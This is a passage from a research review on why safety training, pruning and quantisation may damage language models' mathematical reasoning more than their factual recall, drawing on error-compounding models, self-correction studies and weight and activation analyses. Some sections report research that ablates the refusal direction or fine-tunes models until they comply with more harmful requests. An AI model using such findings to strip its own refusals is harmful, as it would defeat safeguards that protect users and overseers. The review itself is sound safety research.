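Removing layers doesn't always make long answers worse, either. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, summaries of news articles stayed about as good as before unless the model's text became incoherent in general. An earlier study of Llama-2 70B, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), found that removing any layers at all lowered GSM8K scores. MMLU scores held steady until many more layers were removed, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option.

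The lost mathematical ability was also hard to restore. Shrestha's team retrained all the remaining weights of the pruned models on GSM8K solutions written by the original, unpruned models, which is close to the best case for retraining. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%.

The two kinds of pruning change a model differently, which could explain why these results seem to contradict Jin's. Deleting scattered weights thins out every layer but keeps the sequence of processing steps intact, while deleting a layer removes one of the steps. If a calculation depends on a particular step and facts are spread over many layers, thinning would hurt recall first and removing a layer would hurt mathematics first. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

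### Quantisation

A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so quantisation adds a small rounding error to nearly every weight. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, measured its effects on recall and reasoning separately, using 293 combinations of models and settings. They fitted a formula in which accuracy, corrected for guessing, depends on the number of bits B:

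−ln(accuracy) = K × (log₂ B)^β

K stands for the effect of model size and other settings. A more negative β means that accuracy falls more as bits are removed. For Qwen3 models, β was −1.356 for reasoning and −0.964 for recall, and Zhou's team concluded that reasoning depends most on precision. For Llama-3 models, the values were almost equal, at −1.645 and −1.596.

Even the Qwen3 difference is modest. If a Qwen3 model starts at 60% on both kinds of task, the formula predicts that going from 4 bits to 3 lowers reasoning to about 50% and recall to about 53%. For Llama-3, both scores fall to between 47% and 48%. The starting scores can matter more than β. If a Qwen3 model starts at 60% on reasoning but only 30% on recall, it would lose 17% of its reasoning score and 26% of its recall score.

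The contrast is sharper at 2 bits. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed at everything. In models with 4 billion or more, careful settings could rescue recall, but none rescued reasoning. Zhou's reasoning category is broad, though, and includes both GSM8K and multiple-choice science questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

*Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that quantizing models to 4 or 8 bits usually reduced factual recall modestly. The losses were larger in smaller models, and recall occasionally improved.

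Whether quantisation harms mathematics more than factual recall depends on how difficult the problems are. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) quantised Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with the AWQ method. The model's score fell by 0.6% on GSM8K, by 8% on MATH, and from 10 to 1.1 on AIME. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), 3-bit quantisation with GPTQ lowered one reasoning model's score from 93.2 to 91.0 on MATH and from 45.6 to 30.0 on AIME. A 10% loss on TriviaQA would be larger than the reasoning model's loss on MATH but much smaller than its loss on AIME, so whether reasoning or recall looks more fragile could depend on which mathematics test is used.

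Harder problems also need longer solutions, so we can't use these results to separate the effect of difficulty from that of errors accumulating over more steps. The damage did go beyond arithmetic. When Li's team classified the mistakes, they found that quantisation mainly added misapplied methods and calculation errors, and added fewer misunderstandings of the underlying concepts.

Compressed reasoning models can also lose accuracy by writing too much. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model's average reasoning trace on GSM8K grew from 386 to 799 tokens, while its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. On AIME, its accuracy fell by 14.0 points, and the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose by 13.1 points. Some of those answers might have been correct with a higher limit.

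The text that developers use during compression also affects how much reasoning ability a model loses. Many pruning methods adjust the remaining weights so that each layer's output on sample text stays close to the original. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, point out that this sample usually consists of prompts, although a reasoning model spends most of its time on its own reasoning traces. Adding those traces to the sample significantly improved the pruned models. Similarly, Wang's team restored most of the mathematical ability lost in unlearning by adding reasoning traces to the retain set. In both cases, part of the apparent fragility of reasoning came from omitting these traces from the text used to preserve the model's behavior.

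## Do small errors add up over long answers?

Small errors do add up over long answers, which can make mathematics scores fall further than recall scores. But the simplest version of this explanation often predicts larger losses on AIME than safety training causes, and it can't explain large losses on questions with short answers. Reasoning models also correct many of their own mistakes, so a safety modification that weakens this ability could do more damage than one that only adds errors.

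### The simplest model

Suppose a solution has n steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happens on the others. If every step has to be right, then

probability of a correct answer = p^n

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states this formula's assumptions: p stays the same throughout the task, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. The paper uses the formula to show that a small gain in p can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. By the same arithmetic, a safety tax that slightly lowers p can greatly shorten them. The table shows what happens if a safety modification lowers p from 0.995 to 0.990.

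| Steps | Correct before | Correct after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 5% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 40% |

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any wrong step spoils the answer, the longest task it can finish half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. Lowering p from 99.5% to 99% cuts that length from about 138 steps to 69. A trivia question is more like a single step, where a loss of half a percentage point would be hard to detect.

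We can also use the formula to estimate p from a final score. In Huang's experiment, DirectRefusal lowered the MATH-500 score from 91.6% to 48.8%. If each problem takes 20 steps, p only has to fall from 0.996 to 0.965 to produce that drop, which would lower the score on a one-step task by about 3 points. If each problem takes 10 steps, the one-step score would fall by about 6 points. In principle, a small drop in p could severely damage a model's mathematics and leave its recall almost intact.

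A step in this sense can't be a token, because reasoning models write correct solutions thousands of tokens long. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts a well-known argument that a 1% error rate per token would leave only 37% of 100-token answers correct. The paper proposes instead that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. If so, an answer twice as long carries much less than twice the risk.

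### Does per-step accuracy stay constant?

Some tasks follow the formula closely. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) kept the type of task fixed and varied the number of operations from 5 to 50. In one task, the model had to track the changing values of seven variables. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly in 98% of trials with 5 operations and 55% with 50. The best-fitting p was 0.987, which predicts 94% and 52%.

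The formula fits poorly on another of their tasks, in which each new alliance or rivalry among ten agents changes other relationships by implication. With the best-fitting p for Claude, the formula predicts 48% correct after 5 updates and 23% after 10, but Claude scored 35% and 5%. One update can require many inferences, so the number of updates is a poor measure of the number of reasoning steps.

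*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four tasks and compared three curves for how performance declines as runs get longer. The curve p^n, which assumes the same accuracy p at each of n steps, fitted best in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. But average accuracy on individual steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Earlier mistakes may have caused part of that fall, since the models rarely recovered once they had gone wrong.

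Sinha's team gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The team separated new mistakes from inherited ones by scoring each turn on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also declined over successive turns.

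To find out why, they edited the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. In such a model, a safety modification that causes a few errors would indirectly cause more, and accuracy on long tasks would fall more than p^n predicts.

Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer didn't have this problem, possibly because their traces didn't refer to the earlier answers. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when the mistake is in the trace itself.

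A longer task can also make its early steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had Qwen3-8B work through a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result:

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

The 48-step version began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step version. The model got all of those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. That is equivalent to p falling from 0.994 to 0.986. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Final scores alone couldn't have revealed this drop over the first 24 steps, because a low score on the long version could equally mean that the model went wrong after step 24.

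Steps also differ in difficulty. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the full strategy for a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few. With 13 checkers on each side, the solution takes 195 moves, and o4-mini never completed it when it had to produce each move separately. When it could look eight moves ahead and combine overlapping predictions, it succeeded in 76% of runs. A modification that disturbs one of these hard steps could therefore ruin a long solution while barely changing average accuracy per step.

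### Errors that build up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the assumption of independent errors. They tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including long sums and list reversal, and report that a formula like p^n doesn't fit the results well. In their alternative, small inaccuracies in attention build up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which the error can point. With two directions, it simplifies to

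probability of a correct answer = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. It fits most of their data closely, though it failed completely on one task. The table compares the two formulas when a modification roughly doubles the error rate, with r rising from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

| Length | p^n, with p from 0.995 to 0.990 | Threshold formula, with r doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% → 90.4% | 100% → 100% |
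| 50 | 77.8% → 60.5% | 98.2% → 86.5% |
| 100 | 60.6% → 36.6% | 63.2% → 39.3% |

The formulas nearly agree at 100 steps but not at 10, where the threshold formula predicts no loss. If that formula is right, a model could keep its full score on GSM8K but lose much of its score on AIME. The short problems that Zou's team used to test circuit breakers couldn't have revealed such a loss.

### Recovery from wrong steps

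The assumption that one mistake ruins the answer is wrong for reasoning models. In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the traces of nine open reasoning models. They used 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, plus smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

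- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong next step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic

The model then continued from the altered trace eight times. It counted as having recovered on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct. Most models recovered on nearly all problems after every type of change, though early changes did more harm than late ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also found that a small error in the first step of a trace lowered accuracy substantially.

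Larger models recovered even from several mistakes, although under p^n a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The team inserted up to five wrong steps into reasoning traces on logic problems and let the model write a paragraph of its own reasoning after each. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. Over the same range, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

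Recovery made the traces longer. A single wrong step lengthened them by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, and by almost 400% in the ninth. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened them by at least 53%, and by 665% in the smallest model. As with pruned models, the model can then lose points if answer length is limited.

These recovery rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The problems were all within the models' ability, and another model wrote the wrong steps, which may make them easier to notice than a model's own mistakes.

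The paraphrases did the most consistent harm, although they were meant to preserve the content of the trace. Normally, about 15% of sentences in a trace express doubt about what came before, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The share was about 7% in the paraphrased text, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the paraphrase came early, several models wrote traces about 60% shorter than before, and accuracy fell. So a change of wording alone can weaken self-correction.

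### Added errors versus lost repairs

We can add repair to the simple model. Let e be the chance of an error on each step, and s the share of errors that the model later repairs. Only unrepaired errors spoil the answer:

probability of a correct answer = (1 − e(1 − s))^n

Suppose a model makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors. The next table compares a modification that doubles the error rate with one that lowers the repair rate to 60%.

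| | One-step answer, no chance to check | 100 steps, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 98% | 81.9% |
| Errors double to 4% | 96% | 67.0% |
| Repairs fall to 60% | 98% | 44.8% |

The lower repair rate does far more harm to the long answer because it quadruples the unrepaired errors, from 0.2% of steps to 0.8%. It doesn't affect the short answer, which had no room for repairs anyway. A modification like this would produce almost exactly the claimed pattern, with mathematics collapsing and recall unchanged.

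Refusal training could plausibly have this effect, since DirectRefusal trains a model to write one-line traces with no checking. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes a related experiment in which researchers removed reflective phrases such as "wait" from the traces used to train reasoning models. They concluded that self-reflection and long traces are essential to good reasoning. But the average trace also shrank from 11,600 tokens to 300, so the loss in performance may have come from the missing calculations as much as from the missing checks.

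Direct evidence from safety training is mixed. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, measured how uncertain a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was about its next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where its reasoning can change direction. On AIME problems, imitation training on STAR-1 reduced this uncertainty from 3.12 to 2.73 bits, while reinforcement learning on the same requests reduced it only to 3.00. They interpreted the larger drop as a sign that imitation training makes a model explore too little, and linked it to worse reasoning. But the model's AIME 2024 score rose slightly after imitation training, from 46.3 to 46.9.

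Ghosal and colleagues found that deliberately shortening the trace with the LessThink defence lowers scores. Some of the text, including checks, must therefore be necessary, because a shorter trace should have helped if every piece were just a step that could fail.

More checking isn't always better, however. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* examined a reasoning model's errors on 500 questions. The model reached the right answer but didn't give it as its final answer 19 times before quantisation, and 64 times after quantisation with one method. A safety modification could damage self-correction in the same way, by making the model reconsider correct steps.

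### Does the loss grow with length after safety training?

If small errors add up, the drop in accuracy should grow smoothly with the number of steps, even among problems in the same subject and format. The other explanations don't imply this pattern, since damage to shared mechanisms or a forced change of style could hurt a short calculation as much as a long one.

Jia's results allow a rough test, since MATH-500 and AIME are both competition mathematics with written solutions. Under p^n, the logarithm of a score is n × ln(p). A change in p therefore multiplies the logarithm of every score by the same factor, whatever the number of steps:

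ln(score after) / ln(score before) = ln(p after) / ln(p before)

For example, when Jia's team trained Qwen3-8B on R2D-R1, a set of safety-related reasoning traces, its MATH-500 score fell from 96.4% to 91.7%. The factor is 2.36, because 0.964^2.36 is about 0.917. The model's AIME 2024 score should then have fallen from 74.2% to 49.4%, since 0.742^2.36 is about 0.494.

The table makes the same prediction for each kind of training that lowered AIME 2024 scores. CPO is a form of preference learning.

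| Model and training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Predicted | AIME 2025 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, R2D-R1 | 92.0 → 86.8 | 46.3 → 39.6 | 27.1 | 30.5 → 29.4 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, SafeChain | 92.0 → 91.1 | 46.3 → 42.6 | 42.1 | 30.5 → 28.6 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, CPO | 92.0 → 90.8 | 46.3 → 41.7 | 40.8 | 30.5 → 27.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R2D-R1 | 96.4 → 91.7 | 74.2 → 60.1 | 49.4 | 40.6 → 36.0 | 11.9 |
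| Qwen3-8B, SafeChain | 96.4 → 95.0 | 74.2 → 67.6 | 65.9 | 40.6 → 39.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, CPO | 96.4 → 95.6 | 74.2 → 68.3 | 69.1 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 32.6 |

The AIME 2024 results fit the explanation fairly well. In all six cases, the models lost a larger share of their score on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500, and four of the predicted losses are within two points of the real ones. In the two R2D-R1 cases, the real loss was much smaller than predicted.

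The AIME 2025 results don't fit p^n. AIME 2025 was harder for both models than AIME 2024, so under p^n it should involve more steps and scores should fall by a larger share. They fell by a smaller share in every case but one, where the score rose. The same calculation predicts that Huang's DirectRefusal model would solve no AIME 2024 problems, but it solved four.

The most likely reason is that the problems vary in difficulty. If a model nearly always solves some AIME problems and never solves others, its score is low because it can't find a workable approach to the second group, and a few more small errors won't change the score much.

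Variation of this kind also complicates studies of AI agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculated that if an agent's error rate is constant, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Zhao proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a larger gap than predicted, even if the error rate is constant within each task.

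Difficulty may also explain the results that do fit. AIME problems need better ideas as well as more steps. So do the harder levels of MATH-500, where accuracy also tends to fall more. A cleaner test would measure accuracy on a chain like Zhao's at several lengths, before and after safety training, but none of these studies did so.

Large losses on short tasks are harder to explain by small errors adding up. *RAJ-PGA* (2025) reports that DirectRefusal lowered a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on ARC's school science questions from above 95% to about 60%. If each question took one step, a model with that accuracy would almost never solve a 20-step problem. Refusals or unreadable answers may account for some of the loss.

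*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports that preference training unrelated to safety lowered a model's score by 30 points on a task with answers of three to six tokens, but by less than one point on a task with longer answers. Removing layers also destroyed the ability to do single-digit arithmetic, even though the answers were only one token long. In most of the cases Sun's team tested, safety training lowered models' MMLU scores by a larger percentage than their MATH-500 scores, although the MATH-500 problems need far longer solutions.

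## Do safety behaviour and reasoning share internal machinery?

Safety behaviour and reasoning seem to share some internal machinery, but the overlap looks small, and several experiments changed one with little effect on the other. There is no good evidence that safety overlaps less with recall than with reasoning. An overlap between safety and general ability could explain why safety training makes some models worse, but not why it would harm reasoning more than recall.

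The proposed explanation is that refusals and reasoning share some weights or activation directions, while facts are stored elsewhere. Refusal training would then disturb reasoning without affecting the stored facts. This could explain large losses on questions with short answers, which an accumulation of small errors could not.

### The refusal direction

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026) reports that 2024 work by Arditi and others showed that refusal in chat models largely follows one direction in the activations, and that this direction has little to do with the models' other abilities. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found one dominant direction for refusal in Llama 3 8B, but also several smaller ones.

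Yamaguchi and colleagues found that disabling the refusal direction in four reasoning models typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value. This suggests that refusal and reasoning partly overlap in these models. But the figure covers only reasoning benchmarks. A similar loss on a factual recall benchmark such as TriviaQA would suggest that refusal overlaps with the models' general abilities rather than with reasoning in particular.

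### A geometric definition of the tax

Young turns the idea of overlap into a formula. It describes the activations at one layer and uses two vectors of length 1. The safety direction v is the direction in which the model's behaviour becomes safer. The capability direction c is the direction in which the score on one ability, such as mathematics, rises fastest. Safety training shifts the activations by some vector δ, whose length can't exceed a budget B because the training penalises large departures from the original model. Then

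safety gain = v · δ

capability change = c · δ

tax rate for that ability = (v · c)²

largest safety gain at no cost to that ability = B√(1 − tax rate)

Suppose the safety direction is v = (1, 0), the capability direction is c = (−0.3, 0.954), so that v · c = −0.3, and the activations can shift by at most 10 units. Shifting them directly along v, by (10, 0), gains 10 units of safety and loses 3 units of capability. A shift of (9.54, 3) has the same length and gains 9.54 units of safety, but leaves capability unchanged. The tax rate here is 0.09, so the share of the safety gain available without losing capability is √(1 − 0.09), or about 95%. Some training methods try to make this kind of adjustment.

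How much ability the model loses depends on which shift the training makes, so a tax rate of 9% doesn't mean that it loses 9% of its ability. In the example, the direct shift reduced capability by 3 units for a gain of 10 in safety, and the adjusted shift didn't reduce capability at all.

Squaring the inner product also removes its sign, which shows whether safety training hurts or helps the capability. If v · c were +0.3, the tax rate would still be 0.09, but the direct shift would raise the capability by 3 units. Young covers this case separately as a "negative tax", but also says a tax rate of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. The tax rate is also 1 when v and c are the same vector, and then every gain in safety is an equal gain in capability.

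The tax rate can also be misleading when comparing two abilities, because c always has length 1 and the rate therefore ignores how steeply each score responds to a shift. Suppose v · c is −0.3 for reasoning and −0.1 for recall, but the recall score responds four times as steeply. A direct shift of length 10 then lowers the reasoning score by 3 units and the recall score by 4, even though recall has the lower tax rate (0.01 against 0.09).

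Young asserts that reasoning has a higher tax rate than other abilities because it shares machinery with "safety-relevant computation". Young assumes this rather than deriving it from the formula, and measured no tax rates. The supporting example, the experiment by Huang's team, didn't test recall. Young acknowledges that any theory with an adjustable angle would fit such results equally well.

Researchers could test this theory by comparing models with activations of different widths. Models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so unrelated features must overlap slightly. For two random directions in d dimensions, the expected squared inner product is 1/d, so this accidental overlap should shrink as activations get wider. If it causes the damage to reasoning, the damage should shrink too. If the damage levelled off instead, reasoning and safety would share more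 than accidental overlap.

### Measuring the overlap in activations

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring one of Young's tax rates. It studies the reverse problem, in which training on harmless reasoning traces makes a model less safe. After training on 10,000 such traces, Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. GPQA and AIME scores stayed about the same.

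The team defined the safety direction as the difference between the models' average activations on refusals and on compliant answers to 520 harmful requests. They defined the reasoning direction as the difference between average activations on correct solutions and on the model's own wrong solutions to competition mathematics and science problems. Before comparing the two directions at each layer, they rescaled the activations so that the directions in which activations always vary most wouldn't dominate the result.

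The inner product was negative from layer 10 upwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 upwards in the 7B model, with an average size of about 0.13. Two random directions in activations of this width typically have an inner product of about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real. But by Young's formula, an inner product of −0.13 gives a tax rate of only 0.017, which leaves 99% of the safety gain available without a trade-off.

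Even this small overlap may not reflect reasoning ability. The correct solutions were reference answers and the model generated the wrong ones, so the reasoning direction may partly capture a difference in writing style.

The changes in the models' behaviour also only partly matched the shifts in their activations. If reasoning training weakens safety by pushing activations away from the safety direction, both models' activations should have moved that way. The 7B model's activations did so at every layer where the team located the decision to refuse. In the 3B model, some shifts went towards the safety direction and others away from it, almost cancelling out, but its rate of harmful answers rose by nearly as much as the 7B model's.

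The effect was also uncommon. Zhu's team didn't find weaker safety together with intact reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. In the two models that did show it, penalizing movement along the safety direction restored safety and preserved the benchmark reasoning scores, so these models could keep both abilities even if they share some machinery.

The team traced refusal decisions in Qwen2.5-7B to layers 15 to 19. Nepal's team had found that mathematics depends most on layer 23 of the same model. The most important layers for safety and mathematics therefore differ, at least in this model. Safety training could still disturb layer 23 indirectly, because that layer works on the output of earlier ones.

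Zhu and colleagues did not measure a direction for recall. If that direction also had an inner product of −0.13, the overlap would give no reason to expect a larger loss in reasoning than in recall.

### Disabling parts of the network

Disabling part of a network can show whether two abilities depend on it, whereas comparing directions shows only whether they look related. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan and others in which disabling certain neurons made a model less safe and worse at reasoning, which suggests that the two abilities share those neurons.

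Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, found the opposite with attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the output of each head in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. One set of probes was trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and another to tell true answers from false ones on reasoning tasks. They then disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose output best predicted whether a reasoning answer was true.

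Accuracy on the reasoning task fell to about 50%, which is chance level for two options, while accuracy on the safety task stayed close to 100%. Hu and colleagues concluded that current refusals don't rely on deep reasoning, and they report that benchmark scores support this.

The probe results are weaker evidence than they appear. Accuracy on the reasoning task started only a little above 60% in the later layers, so it had little room to fall. The safety task was so easy that even badly damaged activations might have been enough for a probe to succeed. Probes can also detect harmful requests in a model that no longer reliably refuses them. In Zhu's experiment, they still identified such requests with 98% accuracy after the models had become much more likely to comply.

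The experiment also tests only whether refusal depends on the reasoning heads. A model can refuse without those heads, but refusal training may still change them. To explain a safety tax on reasoning, we need to know how changing the safety machinery affects reasoning.

### Shared directions in the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a set of directions in the weights that affects only safety. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the base version's weights from the aligned version's and ranked the directions of this difference by their share of the change.

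Next, they trained the aligned models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each weight update that lay within the top-ranked directions, and compared the result with that from the same number of random directions. The harm score runs from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model and test | Before further training | Random quarter of directions | Top quarter | Whole update |
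|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K after mathematics training | 47 | 50 | 53 | 61 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, harm score after harmful training | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K after mathematics training | 20 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| Llama-2-7B, harm score after harmful training | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

In the Qwen model, the top quarter of directions had a larger effect on both mathematics and harmfulness than a random quarter did. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that these directions have a large effect on whatever the model learns and aren't specific to safety. The Llama-2 results fit this conclusion less well. The top quarter raised the harm score by 0.60, compared with 0.17 for a random quarter, but raised the GSM8K score by only one point more than the random quarter did. In Llama-2, the top directions seem to matter more for safety than for mathematics.

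The team also measured how much whole updates overlapped. For two single directions, their measure equals the squared inner product, which is also Young's tax rate, though they applied it to weights as well as activations. In models they had trained specifically for safety, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful update.

This is some of the best evidence that safety and mathematics training change the same parts of a model. But training on trivia might use those directions too, and the team didn't test that. They tracked MMLU in two models, only to check that general ability was intact, and it stayed within about a point across all settings. The GSM8K scores changed because the team was teaching the models mathematics, so the contrast with MMLU doesn't show that mathematics is more fragile.

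An earlier version listed at NeurIPS 2025, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, reported no evidence of any subspace, or set of directions, that "selectively governs safety". The later paper, published at ICLR 2026, limits the claim to linear subspaces, the only kind the team tested. Ponkshe and colleagues consider their result compatible with the refusal direction. A direction can strongly influence refusals in one trained model without being permanent or used only for safety.

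### Training only the weights that matter for safety

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, ranked individual weights by their effect on safety. They estimated how quickly a model's average safety score changes with each weight and multiplied this by the typical spread of such weights:

safety impact of a weight = |spread × rate of change of the safety score|

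They then trained base models to refuse harmful requests, changing only the 1% of weights with the highest impact. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attacks in the HarmBench test fell from 72.4% to 7.2%, almost as low as the 6.0% they achieved by training all the weights.

Qi and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval. Training all the weights lowered the scores, with a significant drop on GSM8K for Llama3-8B. Training only the 1% of weights most important for refusal left the scores close to the original model's. If refusal and reasoning relied on the same weights, this should have lowered GSM8K scores sharply.

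The damage from full training may therefore come mostly from changes that safety doesn't need. Or changing 1% of the weights may be too little to do much harm, whichever weights they are. Testing GSM8K performance after safety training on a random 1% of the weights would help distinguish these explanations. Also, the capability scores come from instruction-tuned models, while the attack rates come from base models.

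GSM8K and MMLU give a rough comparison of reasoning with knowledge, and the team singled out a drop in reasoning. But the team did not test closed-book recall.

In ordinary models, many of the most safety-critical weights were in the middle layers, in the feed-forward parts and in the part of attention that determines what information passes between tokens. Because feed-forward parts supply much of a model's stored knowledge, this also casts doubt on the idea that facts are stored away from the safety-critical weights.

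In a second experiment, which offers a more useful comparison, Qi's team trained instruction-tuned models on one of three tasks: solving GSM8K problems, sorting news articles by topic, or answering medical questions. In each case they changed only 10% of the weights, chosen either at random or from those with the least impact on safety. The table shows the increase in the success rate of HarmBench attacks, in percentage points.

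| Model | GSM8K, random weights | News, random weights | Medical, random weights | GSM8K, low-impact weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 11.1 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.4 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 0.1 |

With random weights, mathematics training weakened safety by only about 2 percentage points more than medical training did, a difference of roughly eight of HarmBench's 400 requests. If refusal shared much more machinery with reasoning than with knowledge, the gap should have been larger. Training the model to sort news articles, which requires no chain of intermediate results, weakened safety almost as much as mathematics training did.

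Training only the low-impact weights raised GSM8K scores by 6 to 7 points, as much as training random weights did, and barely changed safety. A model can therefore get better at mathematics without changing the weights that matter most for refusals.

Medical questions don't test recall alone, and this experiment measures how new skills affect safety rather than how safety training affects existing skills. The two effects may not be equal, just as Ong's team found that the side effects of steering were often asymmetric.

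### An experiment that could settle the question

To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to measure the overlap of safety with both reasoning and recall, then check whether it predicts the losses. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose arithmetic and trivia questions that the model answers correctly equally often. Both sets should have one-word or one-number answers, so that accumulating errors can't explain a difference. Add longer arithmetic problems as a separate set.
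2. Before any safety training, measure the safety direction and how each score responds to small shifts in the activations. Keep the sign and the steepness of each response, which Young's tax rate discards.
3. Use these measurements to predict the loss on each set of questions for a shift along the safety direction.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests, then repeat the tests. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
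5. Repeat the experiment with models from several families and of several sizes.

Shared machinery would explain the claimed pattern if safety behaviour overlapped more with arithmetic than with trivia, and if the models with the largest gap in overlap also had the largest gap between their performance drops on the two tasks. If the overlaps were equal but performance dropped only on longer problems, errors accumulating across steps would be a better explanation.

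A further test would be to repeat the safety training while preventing movement along the arithmetic direction. If the overlap causes the damage, arithmetic scores should recover and trivia scores should stay the same. If both scores recovered equally, the restriction would probably have helped just by making the overall change smaller.

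## Does confining the change to a few directions spare reasoning?

Confining a safety modification to a few directions can spare reasoning, but a low rank doesn't guarantee it. The choice of directions, the training examples and the learning rate also matter. In one study that added a closed-book recall test, refusal training with LoRA lowered recall by a much larger percentage than MMLU or GPQA scores.

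### What a low-rank update changes

In practice, LoRA also scales the product BA that it adds to the frozen weights W:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank and α sets the scale. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an activation h, the adapter then changes the layer's output by

change = α(a · h)b

Suppose α is 1, a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 2). The adapter adds 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6) to the output when the activation is (3, 4), and nothing when it is (0, 4). It can only change the output along b, in proportion to the activation's component along a.

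On one view, a low-rank update does little to reasoning because it doesn't change activations at right angles to a. The low-rank interference hypothesis is that such an update harms reasoning more than recall. Few activations are at exactly right angles to a, so the adapter would push nearly every token along the same line and disturb every computation that uses that line. This would happen thousands of times in a long solution but only a few times in a trivia answer.

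A low-rank change can also be large, because LoRA multiplies the update BA by α/r, where r is the rank. With α at 16, that factor is 16 at rank 1 but only 0.25 at rank 64.

### Refusal training with LoRA
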